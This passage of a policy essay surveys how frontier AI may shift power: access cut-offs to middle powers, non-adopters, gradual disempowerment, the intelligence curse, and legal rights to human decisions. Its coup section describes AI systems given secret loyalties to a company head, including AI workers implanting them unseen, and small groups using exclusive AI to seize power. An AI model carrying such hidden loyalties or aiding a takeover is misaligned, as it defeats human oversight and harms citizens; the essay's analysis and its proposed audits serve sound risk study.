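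In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public, because it was unusually good at hacking. The company gave it to selected organisations so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software first. A private company thus in effect decided whose banks and power grids got early protection. Segal warns that technology companies could also cut off weaker states in disputes over taxes or regulation.

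Anthropic later extended access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, in June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version (Alasdair Phillips-Robins, Teddy Tawil and Winter-Levy, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, 2026). The government also limited the release of OpenAI's newest model. It later lifted the restrictions on both companies.

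These events are direct evidence that the United States can cut off its allies' access to frontier models within days. They are weaker evidence about coercion, because the government did not publicly demand anything from those allies in return for restoring access. We don't know what a country would concede to get a frontier model back, or how long American companies would accept losing foreign customers.

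The value of access also depends on how good the alternatives are. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in late June that freely available models had already closed the gap. Epoch AI measured a lag of six or seven months in October, so that claim looks too strong. But if the lag stays that short, keeping a model from other countries gives its owners only about half a year's advantage in hacking. That is still enough time to repair a lot of software and to break into many networks that have not been repaired.

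### States that cannot compete at the frontier

The June cut-off mattered most to middle powers, countries such as France, India, Japan and South Korea that have large economies but cannot match American or Chinese spending on AI. Winter-Levy and his co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, argue that the right strategy for these countries depends on two things. One is how fast the best AI improves. The other is how far it is ahead of cheap or open alternatives, which they call the frontier premium. Together these give four scenarios:

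| | Best models far ahead | Alternatives nearly as good |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | Chokepoint World | Transform or Die |
| Slow progress | Tiered Access | Adopt for Advantage |

Chokepoint World is the most dangerous scenario for middle powers. In it, a few companies have AI that nobody can copy, partly because they have learned to block distillation, and the United States has both the means and the motive to restrict access. A middle power can best protect itself by controlling something the United States needs, such as a step in making chips. Where the alternatives are nearly as good, a cut-off does less harm, and a country gains more from using AI well. The measurements from 2026 best fit the "Transform or Die" scenario, in which progress is fast and the best AI has a fairly small advantage over the alternatives. That advantage could grow quickly if American companies stopped distillation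 or Chinese companies ran short of chips.

In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) recommend that middle powers compete in the use of AI, arguing that they can match or even beat the superpowers at adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. High rates of AI use in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates suggest this is possible. But a country that relies on a foreign model to run its hospitals and tax offices has more to lose if its access is cut off.

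Forethought suggests that heavy use protects a country, because the AI company would lose more by cutting it off. That is true of the company, but the government made the June decision. A country that provided 2% of an AI company's revenue could depend on that company for a fifth of its own office work, so being cut off would hurt the country far more than the company. Forethought also suggests that countries host secure data centres in return for guaranteed access, and buy shares in the leading companies. A country could keep using a data centre on its own soil during a dispute, provided it could run the models without the company's help.

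Anton Leicht, in *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers*, thinks trade ties will be enough to secure middle powers' access to advanced AI only while it is mostly a civilian technology. If countries come to need near-frontier AI to defend themselves, the states that have it will guard it more closely, and middle powers will also need strategic leverage. In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed, he discussed a joint project by several middle powers to build their own frontier model, which he thinks probably won't happen. They would have to pay for it as they pay for warplanes, without expecting a profit, and might have to threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment to stop the United States from blocking it.

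As a fallback, Leicht suggests that each country work out what would still be scarce if intelligence became abundant, and get hold of it. The Netherlands, for instance, has ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Leicht calls this solution imperfect, because the United States would still have more leverage and a reason to build its own replacements.

Control of such a bottleneck seems to give a country much more leverage if the country can also withstand retaliation. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many electronic and military products need, and the United States agreed to a truce that eased some of its own trade measures. The Netherlands has had less freedom to use its position. It restricted ASML's sales to China partly because of American pressure, and ASML's machines contain American parts. In Mohseni's model, control of a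 scarce input protected the people who held it and left everyone else dependent on goodwill.

Another option is to side with one superpower. Chatham House, a British research institute, notes that this gives a country advanced AI quickly and without most of the development cost. But the country may have to accept its partner's standards and rules, and it has few alternatives if the partner's priorities change. The allies that lost access to Mythos in June had already sided with a superpower.

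Experts disagree about how widely the ability to produce frontier AI will spread. For *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (July 2026), the Council on Foreign Relations asked more than 350 foreign policy specialists from around the world how many actors would have this ability in 2035. About 46% expected only two or three, and 54% expected dozens of states and other groups. Only 10% gave an answer near the middle of the scale. More than 65% thought a major open-source release would spread the ability, while 53% thought a conflict between the United States and China would concentrate it.

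The survey records opinions, and the respondents expressed low confidence in theirs. Still, an even split among informed people is a reason for a small country to prepare for more than one scenario.

The respondents agreed much more about rules. More than 80% expected international governance of AI in 2035 to be closer to fragmented than to coherent, and their average score was 32 out of 100, with lower scores meaning more fragmented. If they are right, a state without nuclear weapons, control of a bottleneck or a reliable ally will have little international law to appeal to when a stronger state cuts off its access to advanced AI.

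## People and groups that do not adopt AI

So far, researchers have found little difference in pay between people who use AI and similar people who don't. The more worrying arguments are that both groups could lose power because employers and governments might stop needing them.

### Refusing AI and lacking access to it

Some non-adopters object to AI, while others lack access to it or don't know how to use it. Surveys often count them together. In early 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 34% of American adults had ever used ChatGPT. The share was 58% among adults under 30 and 10% among those 65 and over. About half of college graduates had used it, compared with 18% of people who had not studied beyond high school. These figures don't show how many non-users had decided against it, and use has grown since.

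The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 18,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations about ChatGPT around the end of 2023. Many non-users thought it could save them time but didn't use it because their employers restricted it or they felt they needed training first. Women were 16 percentage points less likely than men to have used it for work.

Training and free access would help these workers, but not people who object to AI on principle. Those people need a way to earn a living and deal with the authorities without it. Even among people who have access to AI, some have better models than others. In Anthropic's marketplace trial, people with the weaker model got worse prices and did not seem to notice.

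### Differences in pay and work

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 2023 and 2024 to official records of pay and hours. After chatbots arrived, users' pay rose no faster than non-users', and the data ruled out an average effect larger than about 1%. The study followed the same people over time because workers who used ChatGPT already earned slightly more before it existed, so simply comparing the two groups' pay would exaggerate ChatGPT's benefits. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time, but very little of that gain reached their pay.

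This is good evidence about the first two years of chatbots in Denmark, where collective agreements limit how quickly pay can change, but weak evidence about the agents of late 2026, which can do far more of a person's job.

An advantage of experiments is that researchers decide who uses AI. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, randomly allowed or banned AI for each of 246 tasks done by 16 experienced programmers. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, though they believed it had made them faster. In a follow-up reported in February 2026, returning programmers seemed to be about 18% faster with AI and new recruits about 4% faster, but neither result clearly differed from zero. Many participants had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. These were probably the tasks where it helped most, so the follow-up may understate the benefit.

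*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used American payroll records to compare occupations by their exposure to AI, but did not observe which workers used it. After late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs, such as programming and customer service, fell 13% relative to less exposed jobs. Economists disagree about how much of the decline AI caused, since technology companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic. Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger compared American companies and found that those adopting generative AI cut back on hiring junior staff relative to those that did not.

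If these studies are right, whether a person uses AI doesn't reliably predict whether AI will hurt them. A retired teacher who refuses to use it loses nothing, while a young programmer who uses it every day may fail to find a job because companies use it too.

### How competition punishes refusal

The political scientist Allan Dafoe argues in *On Technological Determinism* (2015) that economic and military competition can push societies towards the same technologies, whatever their members would prefer. He calls this military–economic adaptationism, and it gives a general reason to expect that refusing AI will become harder. When one group adopts a technology that makes it richer or stronger, its rivals lose customers or territory. The rivals can then adopt the technology too, shrink, or come under the first group's control. After enough rounds, most of the remaining groups have adopted,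 even if all of them would have been happier had nobody done so.

A furniture maker who refuses AI could lose income this way. Suppose she sells a chair for 100, of which 40 pays for wood and 60 for her time. Other makers use AI for design, orders and accounts, which cuts their working time by a quarter, and competition lowers the price to 85. She now earns 45 for the same work, a quarter less than she would in a world without AI, even though nobody has threatened her. However, she may also pay less for other people's products.

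She could avoid the loss if enough customers would pay extra for a chair made without AI. Some probably would, as some already pay more for handmade goods, but they are less likely to care whether AI prepared her tax return.

Dafoe thinks the argument works best for large societies over long periods, and that local choices matter more at smaller scales. It also applies only when rivals can reach each other, which is why Tokugawa Japan could neglect its weapons for two centuries. It can fail to hold when a strong government protects those who would lose, or when rivals agree to give up a technology together, as they sometimes can. The technology also has to help with whatever the groups are competing for. If they are competing on number of descendants, for example, the Amish are doing much better than their neighbours who drive cars.

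*No True Scotland*, an essay on technological history, collects cases of premodern societies that took surprisingly different technological paths and concludes that the workable paths are broader and more numerous than we would naively assume. This is a fair objection to the idea that technology can develop in only one way. It is weaker evidence that an unusual choice will last once a competitor arrives, because many premodern societies had little contact with each other, while companies today can sell software worldwide within hours.

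In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) cites the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Under Dafoe's argument, people can make that choice, but those who refuse a technology may suffer for it, so the people who depend least on outcompeting others are the freest to choose.

### Institutions that no longer need people

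Adopting AI might protect the furniture maker from her competitors, but it would not help if nobody needed human workers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that governments, markets and culture serve people partly because they depend on them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Companies need workers, and customers with wages to spend.

As AI replaces people in these roles, each loss of influence could cause another. Workers who lose their wages have less say in what companies produce and can no longer stop production by striking. Companies that own AI can spend their profits lobbying for laws that favour more automation. AI-made media and companions might also shape what people want. Most people could end up with little influence even if every AI system does what its owner asks.

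Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument about money in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Suppose a government spends 10 on schools and later collects an extra 15 in taxes from better-educated workers. It gains 5, so even a selfish ruler would fund the schools. If AI does most of the work, the same schools might raise only 3 in extra taxes. The government would then lose 7, and would keep funding the schools only if voters could insist on it or leaders cared about citizens.

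Drago and Laine compare this to the resource curse, the tendency of countries that live off oil or minerals to neglect their people. The evidence for the curse is mixed. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had the same autocrat for decades. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea still had 109 in 2010, down from 263.

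The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to the threat of revolt. Oman's rulers faced a serious rebellion in the early 1970s, so they had reason to buy support. Drago and Laine accept this explanation but doubt that the threat of revolt would work against a government with AI surveillance and armed drones. If they are right, AI would leave people unable to pressure their government by withholding useful work or credibly threatening to rebel.

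Norway escaped the curse in another way. It was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine cite research by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on holding AI agents responsible for harm, argues that the remedy for most disempowerment is political because people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. Norway's experience gives this argument some support. Rich democracies also spend heavily on pensioners, whose work they no longer need, partly because pensioners vote. But today's workers also support pensions because they expect to retire, and the owners of AI companies have no similar reason to expect that they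 will one day depend on a wage earner's benefits. Norway also still needed Norwegians to run its ministries and serve in its army, so its experience doesn't show whether voting rights would survive once a government no longer needed its people.

Another proposal is to tax AI before governments lose interest in their citizens. *Position* (2026) recommends doing this through a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. The paper overstates the danger when it says that most people in states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. A drawback of the proposal is that a government that lives off a token tax depends on AI companies for its revenue, much as an oil state depends on oil. The tax would help most where citizens already control how the government spends the money. Countries might also hesitate to tax AI heavily if they feared that companies would move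 elsewhere.

### Resistance and the time to respond

Jedlička objects that accounts like Kulveit's describe a society sliding towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. These accounts include feedback that makes matters worse, such as lobbying by AI companies, but leave out feedback that would slow the process. People who expect to lose their jobs may strike, vote for bans or attack data centres long before AI can replace them. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers' belief that a bank will fail makes it fail. He thinks such reactions, as well as the technology itself, may cause some of the most serious disruption. He calls this kind of break in society a social singularity.

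That seems a fair criticism of any forecast in which nobody fights back, though it does not show that those who resist would win. They have the most leverage early, while employers still need them, but that is also when the danger is easiest to dismiss.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises two further doubts. First, handing decisions to AI might not be bad. People are often selfish and incompetent, and an aligned AI might govern better and give them more of what they want. Their living standards could improve, but they would depend on the AI staying aligned and have less power to correct it if it did not. Second, the essay suggests that society might be able to deal with these problems as they appear, unlike AI takeovers and coups, where it may be too late to respond once the danger is obvious.

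How much time people have depends on how quickly organisations change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. For example, even if drug discovery speeds up, clinical trials must finish before new drugs can cure anyone. They think existing institutions provide stability but need serious reform. They also criticise people who defend the status quo for its own sake, such as those who resist self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers.

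Electric power took about 40 years to show up clearly in productivity because factories had to reorganise around it, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. AI may take far less time, since it needs less new equipment in an office than electric motors did in a factory. Even so, hospitals, courts and schools rarely change as fast as software.

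A slow transition gives voters time to act, but they may not use it. As in the bargaining models, this time helps the side losing power only if that side secures terms that will still bind the other side later.

### Taking power without many helpers

Slow adoption across society offers less protection against a coup, because the plotters would need AI in only a few places. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that even dictators need soldiers to follow orders, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

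Suppose a coup needs 20 officers and each has a 90% chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 go along is only 12%. If AI reduces the number needed to five, the chance rises to 59%. Real officers watch each other and tend to join whichever side seems to be winning, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much protection comes from needing many people.

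Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could remove that protection:

- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him.
- The head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that it sells to others, including the armed forces. AI workers that were already loyal to him could do this without any employee knowing.
- A few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan strategy, persuade people, hack their opponents' systems or design weapons, until they were strong enough to seize power.

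Of these, exclusive access needs the fewest people at the start. A small group inside an AI company or a government could have the equivalent of thousands of expert advisers and hackers while everyone else had only older models. The group could use the AI to gain influence step by step, so it would not need control of an army at first. After a successful coup, strikes and civil disobedience might achieve little, since AI could do the strikers' work.

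People who use AI every day would be in much the same position as everyone else outside the group, because their assistants would be older models and might even be secretly loyal to the plotters.

This route's weakness is that the lead has to last. Kapoor and colleagues expect very capable models to remain widely available, and open-weight models were only months behind the best commercial ones in 2026. Defenders with slightly older AI and far more computing power might still stop a small group. But Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, which shows that a company can keep an unusually dangerous capability to itself and chosen partners for a while. A lead of a few months could be enough if the group only needed to break into the right systems.

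In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue that even artificial general intelligence doesn't promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, a usurper would still need many human officials, who could refuse to cooperate. That would make it hard to govern a country for long, but it might not stop the usurper from seizing power. Frightened officials have also often kept working for new rulers.

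*What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, The Cognitive Revolution's page for an interview with Davidson, gives a 10% chance of AI-enabled coups over the next 30 years. That averages about a third of a percent per year, though Davidson would probably not expect the risk to be spread evenly. The estimate is a personal judgement, since no such coup has happened.

Davidson and colleagues recommend checking AI systems for secret loyalties, sharing the most capable ones among several institutions, and having governments buy critical systems from more than one supplier. These measures are meant to ensure that, as in the past, nobody can seize power without the cooperation of many others. The measures depend on companies and officials accepting limits on themselves while they have the advantage.

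### Choosing AI as the Amish choose tools

Some writers think people should decide more deliberately which AI to accept. The magazine *The New Atlantis* takes the word "Amistics" from Neal Stephenson's novel *Seveneves* (2015), where it means the choices cultures make about which technologies to use. All cultures in the novel make such choices, but often without noticing. The magazine argues that communities should first decide how they wish to live and then decide which technologies fit.

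The article contrasts this with attempts to find values for AI that suit everyone. In one OpenAI-funded project, a chatbot asked about 500 people how ChatGPT should answer difficult moral questions, then had them compare the values behind their answers. Eighty-nine percent of participants thought the process had represented their preferred value fairly. But a company can ask its users how a chatbot should behave without asking whether they want one. The article quotes the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who wrote that power belongs to those who decide which alternatives others can choose between.

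AI is harder to keep out of a community than cars are. The community can ban AI from its homes and schools, but its members may still apply to a bank that uses AI to assess loans or visit a hospital that uses it to read scans. For them to avoid AI there too, the majority would have to accommodate them. That would be a bigger concession than most Amish exemptions, because every bank and hospital would have to maintain a separate process for a small group.

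In *The Amish approach to AI* (Prospect, 2024), the internet scholar Ethan Zuckerman proposes that scholars consider what a tool would do to their work before adopting it, as Amish communities do. He gave Google's NotebookLM a long paper from his research group, and it produced a good summary with accurate footnotes. He worries that students who rely on such tools will never learn to read closely and combine ideas, and that he might lose the skill himself.

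Universities can enforce such a rule on students, at least in supervised exams, and they have a reason to keep it as long as they need people who can check what AI writes. Enforcing it among scholars is harder. If journals and hiring committees reward the number of papers, scholars who read everything themselves will fall behind, as in Dafoe's argument. A profession could prevent this by changing what it rewards, but a university that did so alone might lose staff and funding to the others.

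Zuckerman also defends the Luddites, the English textile workers who attacked selected machines in the 1810s, as skilled activists with a sensible grievance. Unions were illegal, so they had few lawful ways to bargain. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the government sent thousands of troops against them.

### Rights to a human decision or an offline service

Legal rights could protect people who refuse AI without requiring them to live in a separate community. Since 2018, European Union law has limited fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing someone a loan. These decisions are allowed if another law authorises them. They are also allowed if they are necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly accepted them, but the person can then ask for a human to intervene. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that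 a credit score can count as such a decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

This right is more likely to last than a religious exemption, because anyone may want to challenge a machine's decision, including people who like AI. But lawmakers can narrow it when they find it inconvenient. Britain inherited the EU rule and relaxed it in 2025, allowing most fully automated decisions as long as people can contest them and ask for human intervention. It kept stricter limits on decisions that use sensitive information, such as health records.

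The right to have a person review a machine's decision can become a formality. A clerk who approves 200 machine decisions an hour has 18 seconds for each. The clerk needs enough time, knowledge and authority to overrule the machine, and an organisation that adopted AI to save money will be reluctant to provide them.

A right to offline service helps people who lack internet access as well as people who refuse to go online. In 2022 France's highest administrative court ruled that if the government required foreigners to apply for residence permits online, it had to help those who struggled and offer another way to apply to those who still could not manage. In 2023, 94% of voters in the Swiss canton of Geneva approved a constitutional right to digital integrity, which includes a right to an offline life. Such a right might have helped the Amish in Minnesota whose county moved its building permits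 online.

These services become harder to defend as fewer people use them. If a network of public counters costs 1 million a year to run and 200,000 people use it, each user costs 5. If only 10,000 people use it, each costs 100, and officials will want to close it. A constitutional right makes closure harder, but a court may still accept a telephone line in place of a counter, and an AI may answer the calls.

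The majority's strongest reason to keep paying for staffed government offices may be that it needs them as a backup. Everyone needs a counter or a human clerk when a network fails or a cyberattack shuts down a government website, and a government that has closed its offices and dismissed the staff cannot reopen them quickly.
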